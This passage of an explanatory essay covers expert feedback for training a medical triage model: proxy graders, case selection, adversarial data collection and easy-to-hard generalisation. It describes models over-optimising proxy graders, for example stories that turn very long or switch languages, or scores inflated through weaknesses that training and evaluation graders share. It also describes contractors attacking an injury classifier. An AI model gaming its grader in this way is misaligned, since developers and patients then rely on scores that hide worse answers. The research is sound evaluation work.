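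The table shows what share of the gap each kind of proxy grader recovered and how many fewer expert-graded answers it needed than direct training.

| Proxy grader | Short stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, never corrected | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics in the prompt, updated in rounds | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
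| Fine-tuned on smaller batches of critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with about 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on the largest batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Even the figures for the uncorrected grader are optimistic, because Ye and Benton used the expert to find the last checkpoint (saved copy of the model) before scores fell. A developer without expert checks could easily have trained past that point.

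On stories, the first set of rubrics was a large improvement over the original prompt. Updating them added very little, because most of the gain had come by the first update. After that, the proxy grader tended to give nearly every story close to full marks. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation within each group, so small, possibly random differences between near-perfect scores can produce advantages as large as real differences did before. On experiment plans, the rubrics did no better than the uncorrected grader. Haiku 4.5 may already have had most of the information a rubric could provide.

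Putting examples of the expert's grading in the prompt worked even less reliably. Giving each story topic its own examples recovered about 35% of the gap, but the same approach did nothing for experiment plans. A developer who can only change the grader's prompt should probably expect one useful correction rather than steady progress over many rounds.

Fine-tuning did much better, but training Qwen3-8B on a small batch of critiques made it agree with the expert less than it had with no training. Agreement improved only with more data and repeated passes over it. The lightest version that Ye and Benton tested on stories began with 3,000 expert critiques and added 1,500 in each round.

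### Critiques against bare scores

Written critiques also worked better than scores alone. Ye and Benton trained another proxy grader on only the expert's scores, with as much data as their largest fine-tuning run. Over-optimisation set in within 200 steps in every round, even though each update brought the grader back into agreement with the expert for a while. A grader trained on critiques without the scores did as well as graders trained on both.

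The graders differed in more than the feedback they received, though, because the score-only grader had to produce a number straight away, while the others wrote out their reasoning first. Some of the advantage may come from reasoning before scoring, which a developer could get without asking doctors for critiques. An earlier result, however, suggests that written feedback helps by itself. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) trained models directly on written feedback and, on summarisation, matched a standard reinforcement learning method with 20% of the samples.

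Ye and Benton found that the choice of stories for the expert to critique made no clear difference to how well the rubrics worked. They tried choosing stories on which the proxy grader's scores varied most, or differed most from the expert's, and neither method beat choosing at random. Two rubrics written from the same stories differed more than the selection methods did. Each rubric drew on only a handful of stories, so this is weak evidence about how to select thousands of cases for fine-tuning.

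### Is it the fresh answers or just more data?

Ye and Benton also compared the fine-tuned proxy graders from successive rounds by using each one to train a story model from scratch. The graders from rounds two and three recovered the full gap, but the grader from round one, which had been trained only on stories by the untrained model, did not. The graders all agreed with the expert about equally well at the start of the story models' training, but after several hundred steps the later graders agreed better.

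The later graders had also seen thousands more critiques, so the extra data could explain some of this. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a very small language model, an even smaller proxy grader and a much larger reward model in place of human raters. In one version, each round's grader learned only from that round's comparisons, so later graders had no more data than the first. Four rounds still worked far better than one, mainly because the model's scores no longer collapsed when it trained for a long time. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked even better. So both fresh answers and more data seem to help, at least when the rater is a program whose judgements stay the same.

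### Agreement is a poor early warning

Developers could save a lot of expert time if they could predict over-optimisation from how well the two graders agree. Ye and Benton tested this by measuring the correlation between proxy advantage and expert advantage across the answers to each question, then averaging over questions. The average helped in choosing between similar graders, since those with higher correlations usually trained better models. But the expert's scores sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive, and the approximation given earlier nearly always predicted improvement, even when the stories were getting worse.

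They suggest that this happens because quality can collapse much faster than it improves. In one run, the stories suddenly became extremely long and began switching languages. A formula that assumes small, smooth changes will miss a failure like that, so experts still have to read the answers.

Because the correlation is an average over questions, it can also hide a grader's failures on hard triage cases. If it were +0.5 on 95 ordinary fevers and −0.5 on five cases that are hard for the model, the average would still be +0.45, but training on this grader would probably make the model worse on those five cases.

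### How far the results carry over to doctors

The main limitation of Ye and Benton's work is its simulated expert, which was a single judge with one grading prompt. Its scores for the same story varied by 4 or 5 points, but a panel of doctors would also disagree with each other and might change their criteria halfway through.

The savings are also in graded answers, not hours. Claude can write a long critique for very little money, but a doctor might need half an hour to write one, compared with five minutes to give a score. In that case, needing a tenth as many answers would reduce the doctor's hours by only 40%.

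The story experiment provides very little evidence about edge cases. Every prompt was a suggested topic of one to five words, and the test topics came from the same distribution as the training topics. Performance gap recovered is also based on an average, so a triage model could recover 100% of the gap and still misjudge the case of the feverish child with no spleen. Ye and Benton chose their rubrics using 50 of the 150 test topics, which could have raised the rubric scores slightly. They ran each method only once or twice, and results varied considerably even between runs with identical data. This variation matters little when comparing 8% with 80%, but the difference between 35% and 39% on experiment plans could easily be chance.

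### Putting the physicians' work first

In *APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method from the Chinese company Ant Group, experts instead do most of their work before training. Physicians wrote a list of 50 reusable criteria, such as recognising emergencies, referring patients at the right time and asking questions that reduce uncertainty. For each training question, language models pick the relevant criteria and turn them into yes-or-no items. For the feverish six-week-old, the criterion about referral might become "tells the parent to take the baby to hospital now". A proxy grader marks each answer against these items, and the reward is the weighted share of items the answer passes. Physicians therefore don't have to write a rubric for every question, the step that made LexRubric so expensive.

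Every item keeps the label of the criterion it came from, so the system can add up each criterion's failures across questions. At each training step, it finds the criteria that the model's answers fail at least 75% of the time and adds one to a counter for each of the eight worst. When a criterion's counter reaches eight, reinforcement learning can pause for a repair. A stronger model writes better answers to questions on which the model failed that criterion, and the answers that pass a check are used for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning resumes.

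The repair helps when GRPO has no right advice to reward. For example, if all eight answers to a question fail the item about going to hospital, a repair gives the model a correct answer to imitate.

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen models this way, and their HealthBench scores rose by 15 to 18 points. Qwen3-8B went from 44.9 to 60.3. The gains on two multiple-choice medical exams were much smaller, with five of the six below 1.5 points. In a smaller experiment on 500 HealthBench conversations, Qwen3-8B scored 45.4 before training, 50.5 with rubric rewards alone, and 53.5 with both rubric rewards and repairs.

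Much of the apparent benefit of the physicians' criteria could come from careful editing. Training on existing rubrics that didn't come from a shared list gave 47.3, which is 3.3 points lower than training on rubrics based on the physicians' list. But the physician-based rubrics had also gone through an automatic editing stage that removed overlapping and vague items. Without that stage, training on them gave 48.2, less than a point above the existing rubrics.

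These results come from one run per entry, and the HealthBench grader was a language model from the same Qwen family as the grader used in training. If the trained models had learned to exploit a weakness that the two graders share, their scores would rise without any benefit to patients. Wang and colleagues also used 500 of the 5,000 conversations in the final test to choose which checkpoints to keep. Physicians' grades on a sample of the answers would be much more convincing.

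The repair system is also likely to miss rare cases. Suppose 5% of the training questions about referral concern children without spleens, and the model gets only those wrong. Its failure rate on the referral criterion is 5%, far below the 75% needed for a repair. Developers could add a separate criterion for such children, but only if someone had thought of the case. Wang and colleagues let experts change the criteria only between training runs, so a gap that a physician notices early in a run can't be fixed until the run ends.

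### What to decide in each round

The number of grades needed depends on their purpose. Ye and Benton's checks of 100 answers are large enough to reveal a steep fall in quality but would be too small for triage. If 90% of replies are acceptable, two random samples of 100 will often differ by four percentage points through chance alone. A random sample of 100 may also contain only about five cases that are hard for the model. If every check also included 50 known hard cases, the doctors would see a fall in accuracy on them from 80% to 30% as a drop from 40 right answers to 15.

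Updating the grader takes more grades than a check does. A rubric needs only about ten critiques, but Ye and Benton found that measuring a grader's agreement with the expert cleanly takes around 1,000 graded answers. Fine-tuning took thousands of critiques. A team with a few hundred grades from its doctors should probably revise the rubric now and fine-tune once it has more grades.

Within a round, developers also have to decide when to stop training. In Ye and Benton's runs with uncorrected graders, over-optimisation began within a few hundred steps, but the point varied a lot between runs, so the stopping point from the last round is an unreliable guide to this one. Bai and colleagues tried a cheaper way to detect over-optimisation. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the assistant and the other to check it. The two agreed until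 about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. A developer could run this test between expert checks. However, both halves came from the same pool of raters and the same models' replies, so the test would miss any mistake that the two reward models share. Saving the model at every check also lets developers go back to the last good version.

After a bad round, developers can continue from the current model or return to the original one and train it with the improved grader. Wolf and colleagues found that returning to the original was the most reliable choice, and that badly over-optimised models often never recovered. Ye and Benton got good results with both approaches. Restarting takes computing time but no additional expert grades, so it makes sense when the doctors' time is the main expense.

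Pooling the grades from every round is more complicated with real doctors than it was for Wolf and colleagues, because doctors' criteria change over time. Before the developers pool the grades, the paediatrician who added a criterion about ibuprofen should regrade the old replies that mention the drug, or the developers should leave those replies out.

Retraining the proxy grader isn't always the right response when a doctor disagrees with it. In *APTER*, the experts first work out whether the grader misapplied a sound rubric, or whether the rubric or an underlying criterion was wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a rubric for a mathematical proof required only several correct examples, so an answer that proved nothing got full marks. The grader had applied the rubric correctly, so the remedy was to rewrite it. Likewise, a triage rubric that requires only a mention of seeing a doctor would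 pass a reply that tells the parents of a feverish six-week-old to book an appointment next week. More training on that rubric would only make the grader pass such replies more consistently.

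## Choosing which cases the experts see

A physician who spends five minutes on each triage reply can grade about 100 in a working day. Parents may send the model many thousands of messages, so the developers have to choose which conversations she sees. The simplest way is to draw them at random, which gives her roughly the same mixture of cases as real use. A random sample is good for estimating how often the model is right overall, but it contains very few rare cases.

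### What a random sample leaves out

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns a feverish child with no working spleen. A random sample of 2,000 conversations will contain about two such conversations, with a 14% chance (0.999 to the power 2,000) of containing none. To collect 50 of them, the doctors would have to review about 50,000 conversations. At five minutes each and $105 an hour, the review would cost almost $440,000 for this one kind of case.

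Putting off every kind of conversation this rare could leave a large gap, because there are many such kinds. If 200 kinds each make up one conversation in 1,000, together they account for a fifth of everything parents ask, and a random sample of 2,000 conversations will probably miss about 27 of those kinds entirely.

The alternatives to random sampling all choose cases using a clue about where the model may be wrong, so that doctors spend less time on ordinary fevers. Each method misses the failures that its clue doesn't reveal.

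### Cases where the model is unsure

Active learning is a family of methods in which a model's own outputs determine which examples people label next. Its best-known form is uncertainty sampling. The developers run the model on a large pool of ungraded conversations, measure how unsure it is about each one, and send the doctors those with the highest uncertainty. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

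Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th possible answer, and the sum runs over all the answers. With four levels of urgency, entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one level and 2 when it gives each level 25%. Take the Friday-evening fever and the vomiting, very thirsty teenager, with made-up probabilities:

| | Non-urgent | Semi-urgent | Urgent | Emergency | Entropy |
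|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday-evening fever | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% | 1.47 |
| Vomiting, thirsty teenager | 1% | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.24 |

Uncertainty sampling would send the fever case to the doctors but not the teenager's case. The teenager may well have diabetic ketoacidosis, which is an emergency, but the model puts the probability of an emergency at only 1%. Uncertainty sampling misses confident mistakes like this because their entropy is as low as that of the easy cases the model gets right. A bigger pool of cases doesn't help. The doctors never see the mistake, so they never correct it, and the model's confidence will probably stay as high in the next round.

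The fever case is also a poor use of the doctors' time, because they have already agreed to accept either "tonight" or "tomorrow morning" and another review would teach the developers very little. Entropy can be high because the model lacks some piece of medical knowledge or because the case is ambiguous, and the developers can't tell which from the entropy alone. Uncertainty sampling is most useful for cases that are hard for the model but easy for doctors, provided that the model is uncertain about them.

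Entropy is also awkward to apply to written advice. The developers could ask the model the same question 20 times and count how often it recommends each level of urgency. But if all 20 replies recommend the right level and also suggest aspirin, the entropy is zero whether or not the aspirin is safe.

### Cases where two graders disagree

Disagreement between two proxy graders is another sign that a case is worth showing to a doctor. If one approves a reply and the other rejects it, then unless the case is ambiguous, one of them is wrong, and the doctor can decide which. Unlike uncertainty sampling, this can catch a confident mistake by the triage model, because the graders judge the finished reply without using the model's confidence.

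Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, used two graders to score their own company's medical system on HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' questions that OpenAI released in April 2026. The system scored 0.627 out of 1 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 0.659 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The totals were close, but the graders scored individual answers differently. The answers they disagreed on are the obvious ones to show a physician, and a developer who compared only the totals would miss them.

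This method fails when the graders make the same mistakes. Suppose two graders each approve 10 out of 100 dangerous replies. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 18 replies and both approve only one. If eight of their mistakes are the same, they will disagree on four and both approve eight, and no doctor will look at those eight. Graders that come from one model family, or that learned from the same doctors' grades, probably share a lot of mistakes. (Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system itself runs on Gemini models, so their second grader wasn't fully independent of the answers.)

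The developers could instead look for replies on which a proxy grader and the doctors disagree, but the doctors would have to grade the replies before the developers could choose which ones to show them. There isn't much evidence that either clue helps with work like this, and neither beat random selection in Ye and Benton's story experiment.

### Mining real use

Mining means searching records of real conversations for signs of trouble. Developers might look for parents who ask the same question twice, users who tell the model it is wrong, or words such as "splenectomy".

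Searching logs by keyword can be very efficient. Suppose a log of 100,000 conversations includes 100 about feverish children without spleens, and the parent mentions the missing spleen in 60 of them. A keyword search could find nearly all of those 60 for a doctor to review the same day. It can't find the other 40, in which the parent didn't think to mention the spleen and the model didn't ask about medical history, although these are the conversations in which it most needed to ask. Complaints can miss such cases too, because a parent whom the model wrongly reassures may not know that anything went wrong.

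Real use turns up problems that nobody would have thought to search for. For *Data-Model Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2025) interviewed five people who build applications on language models, including banking chatbots and tools for summarising calls. The interviewees described early releases as something like extended beta tests, in which colleagues, testers and the first users kept finding cases that the designers hadn't anticipated. The teams then added a rule to the model's instructions and waited for the next unexpected case. They often kept their test cases only as a list in a shared document.

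HealthBench Professional is a much more systematic example. OpenAI selected 525 of 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a model. According to Cruz and Rey-Blanco, it used stratified sampling, which draws separately from each category so that large categories don't crowd out small ones. Some cases are ordinary requests made in good faith, and others come from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model fail. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that physicians developed a separate rubric for each case. The original HealthBench relied largely on model-generated conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), so it could easily lack kinds of case that occur in practice but that a model wouldn't generate.

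Because OpenAI chose the 525 cases so selectively, scores on them don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use, unless someone reweights the cases to match their real frequency. For example, answers written by physicians scored only 0.437, but this doesn't mean that doctors meet less than half of the standard in their daily work.

The developers also have to decide how much of each conversation to show. In 115 of the 525 cases, the user asks a follow-up question, and a common testing program passes on only the last message. Cruz and Rey-Blanco raised their system's score from 0.610 to 0.660 just by giving it the whole conversation. A doctor has the same problem if she sees only "So can it wait until morning?" and not the earlier message with the baby's age.

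### Twenty rounds of trying to fool a model

Experts can also write cases themselves to try to make the model fail, which is called adversarial data collection. Mercor's experts already do some of this. For example, an emergency physician who has seen a parent describe a tear in the aorta as a pulled muscle can write that case without waiting for a user to submit one like it. However, the method covers only cases the writers think of, and they might concentrate on odd ones that rarely occur.

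In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran adversarial data collection for much longer than anyone had before. In this method, people write examples meant to fool a model. Here the model had to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. The researchers used only ten paragraphs, so that the model could improve quickly, and divided crowdworkers into three groups. The first group wrote sentences without seeing a model. The second saw a model's answer after each sentence and earned a bonus for fooling it, but the model never changed. The third did the same with a model that was retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences a round for 20 rounds.

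Having to fool a model changed what people wrote. In the last round, someone in the first group wrote that Michael Faraday's mother was named Margaret. Someone facing the updated model wrote that Faraday had at least nine uncles and aunts. The reader has to work this out from the paragraph, and the model got it wrong.

To compare the groups, Wallace and colleagues trained a model on each group's sentences and tested it on about 980 other sentences, which researchers had written without trying to fool any model. For the first four rounds, the ordinary sentences produced the best model. After that, adding ordinary sentences helped little, while adding adversarial ones kept improving accuracy. By round 20, the model trained on the third group's sentences made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. Adversarial sentences cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues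 argue that they were better value because more ordinary ones would have added little.

The best model reached 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people, even though it had seen around 700 training sentences about each paragraph. On two outside test sets with different material, the models trained by all three methods did about as well as the starting model. The workers had taught the model a lot about ten paragraphs without making it noticeably better at the general task. For triage, this suggests that 700 cases about fever may do nothing for chest pain, and that the experts should spread their attacks over many conditions.

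We can also learn little about ambiguous cases from the experiment, because Wallace and colleagues removed them, keeping a training sentence only if all three workers, or four out of five, agreed on the answer. The writers were crowdworkers and the models are now very old, so the crossover after four rounds is not a reliable guide for planning. Still, it is a reason to expect that the benefits of adversarial cases will appear late, and that a team that tries them for one round may wrongly give up.

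### An attempt at near-perfect reliability

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested whether adversarial cases could remove almost all failures. They chose a task simple enough for non-experts to judge. A language model read three sentences of a story and added a fourth, and a second model, the classifier, was meant to block the new sentence if it described a character being injured. A failure was any such sentence that the classifier let through.

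Ziegler and colleagues first trained a classifier to detect injuries, using 166,210 labelled story snippets, then attacked it in three ways. Contractors wrote snippets with injuries that the classifier missed, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and contractors then used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score. After each stage, the researchers trained a new classifier with the additional examples, keeping the total number of snippets the same.

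The attacks made the classifier harder to fool. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes, respectively.

This improvement did not show up in a test on random snippets. Ziegler and colleagues drew 100,033 new snippets without selecting for injuries, and labellers found 2,447 injuries among them. The original and final classifiers each missed two. At that rate, people would have to label about 50,000 random snippets to find one failure, which would take nearly 140 hours even at ten seconds a snippet. A contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the random failures are the kind that would turn up in use, while the contractors could write things that the story model might never produce. Still, random sampling is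 a very slow way to find the last few mistakes of a good model.

The remaining failures seemed milder. In a sample of ten snippets that fooled the original classifier, the worst implied that a character had lost a hand. The worst of ten that fooled the final classifier implied only that a character's father had died in the past. One researcher rated the snippets without knowing which classifier each had fooled. However, when the researchers tried to fool the classifiers, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, including direct injuries, partly because they used different tricks. The forty-four-minute figure therefore depends on those contractors as much as on the classifier. A triage team that relies on one emergency physician to write hard cases could miss failures in the same way, so it should at least add a family doctor and a nurse.

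Redwood Research, which ran the project, had aimed for a system that never produced an injury, as far as its makers could tell, and later acknowledged that it had fallen short. Much of the reliability it did achieve came from a very strict setting that also blocked about a quarter of harmless snippets. This hardly affected the stories, since the language model could write another sentence. But a triage model that sent a quarter of mildly ill children to hospital would be useless.

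### Variants of known failures

Once an expert finds a case that the model being trained gets wrong, a language model can very easily write dozens of similar ones. These help the developers find out whether the model failed because of one odd phrase or because it misunderstands a whole kind of case.

Variants need fresh labels, because copying the original label to each one would train the model on mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-3 to turn fewer than 1,500 handwritten training examples into more than 12,500. Labellers judged 46% of the handwritten examples injurious, but only 21% of the paraphrases. The researchers had kept only the paraphrases that the classifier passed as harmless, and in many of them the rewording must have removed the injury. In triage, changing "six weeks old" to "six months old" can change the right advice.

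Lee and Kahng built this step into a system for people who control a model through written instructions instead of retraining it. The system works like this:

1. A language model reads the current instructions and writes inputs that they probably don't settle.
2. The user marks each response good or bad, and gives a reason for any bad mark.
3. The system generates three similar inputs, and the user labels them to see whether the reason still holds.
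4. The system suggests a change to the instructions, which the user can edit or reject.
5. All the new cases join a permanent test set, and the system runs the revised instructions on the whole set.

In one of their examples, a banking chatbot refuses to discuss credit scores because the customer also mentions looking for a job. The user marks the refusal as bad and explains that questions about credit are always in scope. The similar inputs might then mention renting a flat or some other event.

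Twelve university students had ten minutes to try the system on moderating online comments, and ten minutes for a similar task using a plain version with no generated cases or suggestions. They built test sets of 13.4 cases on average with the full system and 7.2 with the plain one. Afterwards, each student labelled 20 real comments, eight of which were borderline. The students' finished instructions matched these labels better with the full system, with an F1 score of 0.68 against 0.58. (F1 combines the share of flagged comments that were flagged correctly with the share of comments needing a flag that got one.) With only 12 students, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088). The full system also suggested changes to the instructions, so even a real improvement might not come from the extra cases.

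Some students complained that the generated cases were too alike. This is the main weakness of variants, because a language model that starts from a failure on credit scores will mostly write cases about credit scores. It can write more cases similar to a known failure, but somebody has to find that failure first. Other students disliked having to rate responses to borderline cases as good or bad, so a version for doctors should let them mark a case as contested.

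### Hard for one model, easy for the next

A case chosen because it fooled one model may be easy for its successor. Ziegler and colleagues' final classifier caught most of the injuries that contractors had written to fool the earlier ones. But the earlier classifiers also missed nearly all the injuries that fooled the final one, which suggests that these failures had been there from the start and nobody had found them. Old adversarial cases are still worth keeping, to check that a mistake hasn't come back, but a high score on them is little help in judging what mistakes remain.

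Wallace and colleagues found that their adversarial sentences also helped a newer model that had played no part in collecting them, but by less. The newer model reached 85.8% accuracy with the adversarial sentences from the third group and 83.1% with the ordinary ones. That is about 16% fewer errors, compared with 26% fewer for the model used to collect the sentences.

Selecting cases that one model got wrong can also make a comparison between models unfair. Suppose two triage models each fail on 40 of the same 1,000 questions, and 10 of these failures are shared. If the developers build a test from the first model's 40 failures, the first model will score 0% and the second will score 75%, although they did equally well on the full 1,000. To compare them fairly, the developers need cases chosen without looking at either model's answers, or an equal number chosen from each model's failures.

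### Dividing up 1,000 reviews

Suppose the doctors can do 1,000 reviews in the next round and the triage model is right in 96% of ordinary conversations. If they reviewed only a random sample, they would find about 40 mistakes. The table gives one reasonable alternative. Its failure rates are guesses, which a team should replace with its own figures after the first round.

| Where the cases come from | Reviews | Assumed failure rate | Failures found |
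|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from real use | 400 | 4% | 16 |
| Mined: model unsure | 100 | 15% | 15 |
| Mined: graders disagree | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Mined: searches of the log | 150 | 10% | 15 |
| Adversarial: new cases by experts | 150 | 50% | 75 |
| Adversarial: variants of known failures | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **181** |

This finds more than four times as many failures, though some of the adversarial ones may be on messages that no parent would write. It also takes more time. If a case that a doctor has to write takes twice as long as one she only has to grade, the 1,000 reviews will take as long as 1,150 ordinary ones. Finding more failures doesn't necessarily make the hard cases better training data. Wallace and colleagues' results are a reason to move some of the adversarial reviews to the random draw in the first few rounds, and to move them back once ordinary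 cases stop helping.

The random share has the lowest yield, but cutting it further would make it harder to tell how often the model fails in real use, which the developers can't estimate directly from any other part of the table. With 400 random reviews, the margin of error on a 4% failure rate is about 2 percentage points. With 1,000 it would be 1.2, so the other 600 reviews would have added very little precision. With only 100, it would be nearly 4, and the developers could hardly tell a model that is right 96% of the time from one that is right 92% of the time. They would also be slow to notice if training on so many emergencies had made the model go back to sending every feverish child to hospital.

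The random draw is also the best protection against failures that leave no clue. Suppose that in three-quarters of the model's mistakes, the model is confident, both graders approve and the parent doesn't complain. The 400 random reviews should contain about 12 of these mistakes. The mined cases will include them only by luck, and the experts will write such cases only if they happen to think of them. Once a doctor spots one, the developers can search the log for similar ones and generate variants, so that the next round's mined and adversarial cases cover that kind of failure too.

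## Moving from easy cases to hard ones

A doctor can grade a reply about an ordinary fever in a few minutes, but a hard case may take her an hour because she has to look up guidelines or ring a colleague. Training a model on easy cases would save a lot of money if the model also improved on hard ones, an effect researchers call easy-to-hard generalisation. Anyone planning the next few rounds of feedback has to guess how large this effect will be before deciding how many hard cases to pay for. Published results differ, partly because the experiments measure difficulty in different ways.

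### Putting a number on difficulty

The obvious measure is the share of models that get a question right, but that depends on which models tried it. If weak models attempt one question and strong models attempt another, both may come out at 50% even though the second is much harder. The Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960 for intelligence and attainment tests, avoids this by giving each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β:

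P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θ − β))).

The model answers correctly 88% of the time when θ − β is 2, 50% when it is 0, and 12% when it is −2. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a question in place of one of the two replies. If training raises θ by 2, accuracy rises from 12% to 50% on the hardest of these questions and from 88% to 98% on the easiest.

A program estimates both sets of numbers by finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain a large grid of right and wrong answers. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, did this for six public test sets, using the published results of more than 4,000 language models on each. Newer models whose results weren't included in the estimates also scored lower on questions with higher β, so the difficulty estimates seem to apply beyond the models used to make them.

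The developers of a triage model won't have 4,000 models to test. They can instead run their own model many times on each case and convert its success rate p:

θ − β = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

If 28 out of 32 replies are acceptable, the difference is about 1.9. But in practice a proxy grader will have to mark all 32 replies. If the grader overlooks aspirin, the cases in which the model recommends it will look easier than they are.

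A high β can also be misleading. Suppose the answer key for the Friday-evening fever accepts only "see a doctor tonight". Every model that recommends the next morning will fail, and the case will look hard when it is really ambiguous. A mistake in the key also makes an easy case look hard. It makes sense for a doctor to check the cases with the highest β before anyone trains on them.

### Hard for doctors, hard for the model

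Kordi and colleagues' results suggest that asking experts to sort the cases by hand instead, as many teams would, would be a poor guide to which cases are hard for the model. They compared β with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, the number of reasoning steps and the length of the answer. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on a set of competition maths problems. On the same problems, the correlation for the number of reasoning steps was −0.08. On a broad multiple-choice test, longer answers went with slightly easier questions.

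Most of these measures only approximate how hard people find a question, though. Only one of the six test sets, on school science, came with experts' own ratings, and none included doctors' ratings of medical cases. Even so, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that models' average accuracy fell as questions got harder by each of their human measures. A measure can predict average accuracy for a large group of questions and still be nearly useless for ranking individual ones.

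For triage, it is better to record both kinds of difficulty, because they affect different decisions.

| | Model usually right | Model often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick for doctors to judge** | An ordinary cold: cheap to grade, but teaches the model little | The vomiting, thirsty teenager: cheap to grade and worth teaching |
| **Slow for doctors to judge** | An obscure drug side effect that textbooks describe well: expensive, and teaches the model little | A tear in the aorta that feels like a pulled muscle: expensive, but perhaps the only way to teach it |

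If the doctors' ratings alone determined the order, the teenager's case would be among the easy ones, and the developers might assume the model could already handle it.

### Two encouraging results from 2024

Hase and colleagues tested models only on hard questions, after training them on easy questions, on hard ones or on none. The questions included school and college science, maths word problems and trivia that takes several steps to work out. Their main measure was

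supervision gap recovered = (score after easy training − score without training) ÷ (score after hard training − score without training).

Suppose an untrained model gets 50% of the hard questions right. Training it on easy questions raises this to 58%, and training it on hard questions instead raises it to 60%. Easy training has then recovered 80% of the gap between no training and hard training. Hase and colleagues usually found that it recovered between 70% and 100%, although they used only ten examples at most in the prompt, or 160 for most of the other methods. The benefit shrank when the training questions were much easier than the test. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

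Ten school science questions can't contain much college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples drew out knowledge the model already had, and they don't claim that it learned new skills. If that is right, easy triage cases will help with hard ones when the model already knows the medicine but doesn't apply it. A model that has read about ketoacidosis thousands of times might only need to learn to take symptoms seriously. But if it has hardly ever read about children without spleens, more examples of ordinary fevers are unlikely to help it triage those children.

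A model can also score a high percentage on this measure and still perform poorly. In the example above, the model gets 42% of the hard questions wrong after training on easy ones.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tried something closer to an expert feedback loop. They used competition maths problems with five levels of difficulty and trained a proxy grader on marked solutions from levels 1 to 3. The grader then scored a model's attempts at all five levels during reinforcement learning, so nobody had to supply answers for levels 4 and 5. The resulting model got 34.0% of the test problems right, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier model trained with reinforcement learning, which had used all five levels. Most of the improvement, however, came on the easy problems:

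| | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| After reinforcement learning with the easy-trained grader | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The test has 500 problems, and these percentages imply that about 262 are at levels 4 and 5. The gain on hard problems is therefore about three extra correct answers.

There is better evidence that the grader itself had learned something useful about hard problems. Sun and colleagues had the model write many solutions to each problem, then compared a plain majority vote on the answer with a vote weighted by the grader's scores. Weighting helped more on hard problems than on easy ones. A grader trained on easy problems may therefore recognise a good answer to a hard problem even when a model trained on easy problems can't reliably write one.

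That would be very useful for triage, since doctors could grade ordinary cases and leave more of the hard ones to the proxy grader. But a maths grader checks similar steps at every level of difficulty. A triage grader trained on ordinary fevers could detect that a reply contradicts itself, but nothing in its training would lead it to penalise a reply that never asks about the child's spleen.

### Ten levels of difficulty instead of two

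Kordi and colleagues got much less encouraging results. They sorted each test set by β into ten equal groups, then fine-tuned each of seven Qwen and Llama models on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine.

Training helped most on questions about as hard as the training questions, and helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, models trained on the easiest questions improved on other easy ones, but the gains shrank quickly in the harder half. When the difference was large, some models did worse than before training. On a set of reasoning puzzles, training on the hardest questions also made models worse at the easy ones. Similarly, training a triage model only on emergencies could make its advice about colds worse.

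Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Hase and colleagues and Sun and colleagues mostly sorted questions by human difficulty. If human difficulty is only weakly related to difficulty for models, their "hard" sets contained many questions that models find easy, and some of what looked like easy-to-hard generalisation was generalisation from easy questions to other easy ones. They also compared two or three broad groups, which combine small and large gaps in difficulty. With ten groups, it is much easier to see where the benefit ends.

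They also report their results differently, so the same scores can produce two different figures that are both correct. Suppose a model scores 40% without training, 41.5% after easy training and 42% after hard training. Hase and colleagues would report that easy training recovered 75% of the gap between no training and hard training, while Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of 1.5 points.

Kordi and colleagues' training method may have made generalisation look worse than it has to be. They adjusted all of a model's parameters in five passes over a single group of about 76 to 1,200 questions, few enough that the model could easily memorise them and their answers. Their models had also already been trained to follow instructions, whereas Hase and colleagues mainly used one that hadn't and so had more to gain from a few examples. Kordi and colleagues also didn't test mixtures of easy and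 hard questions, which most developers would use.

### When training on easy cases does carry over

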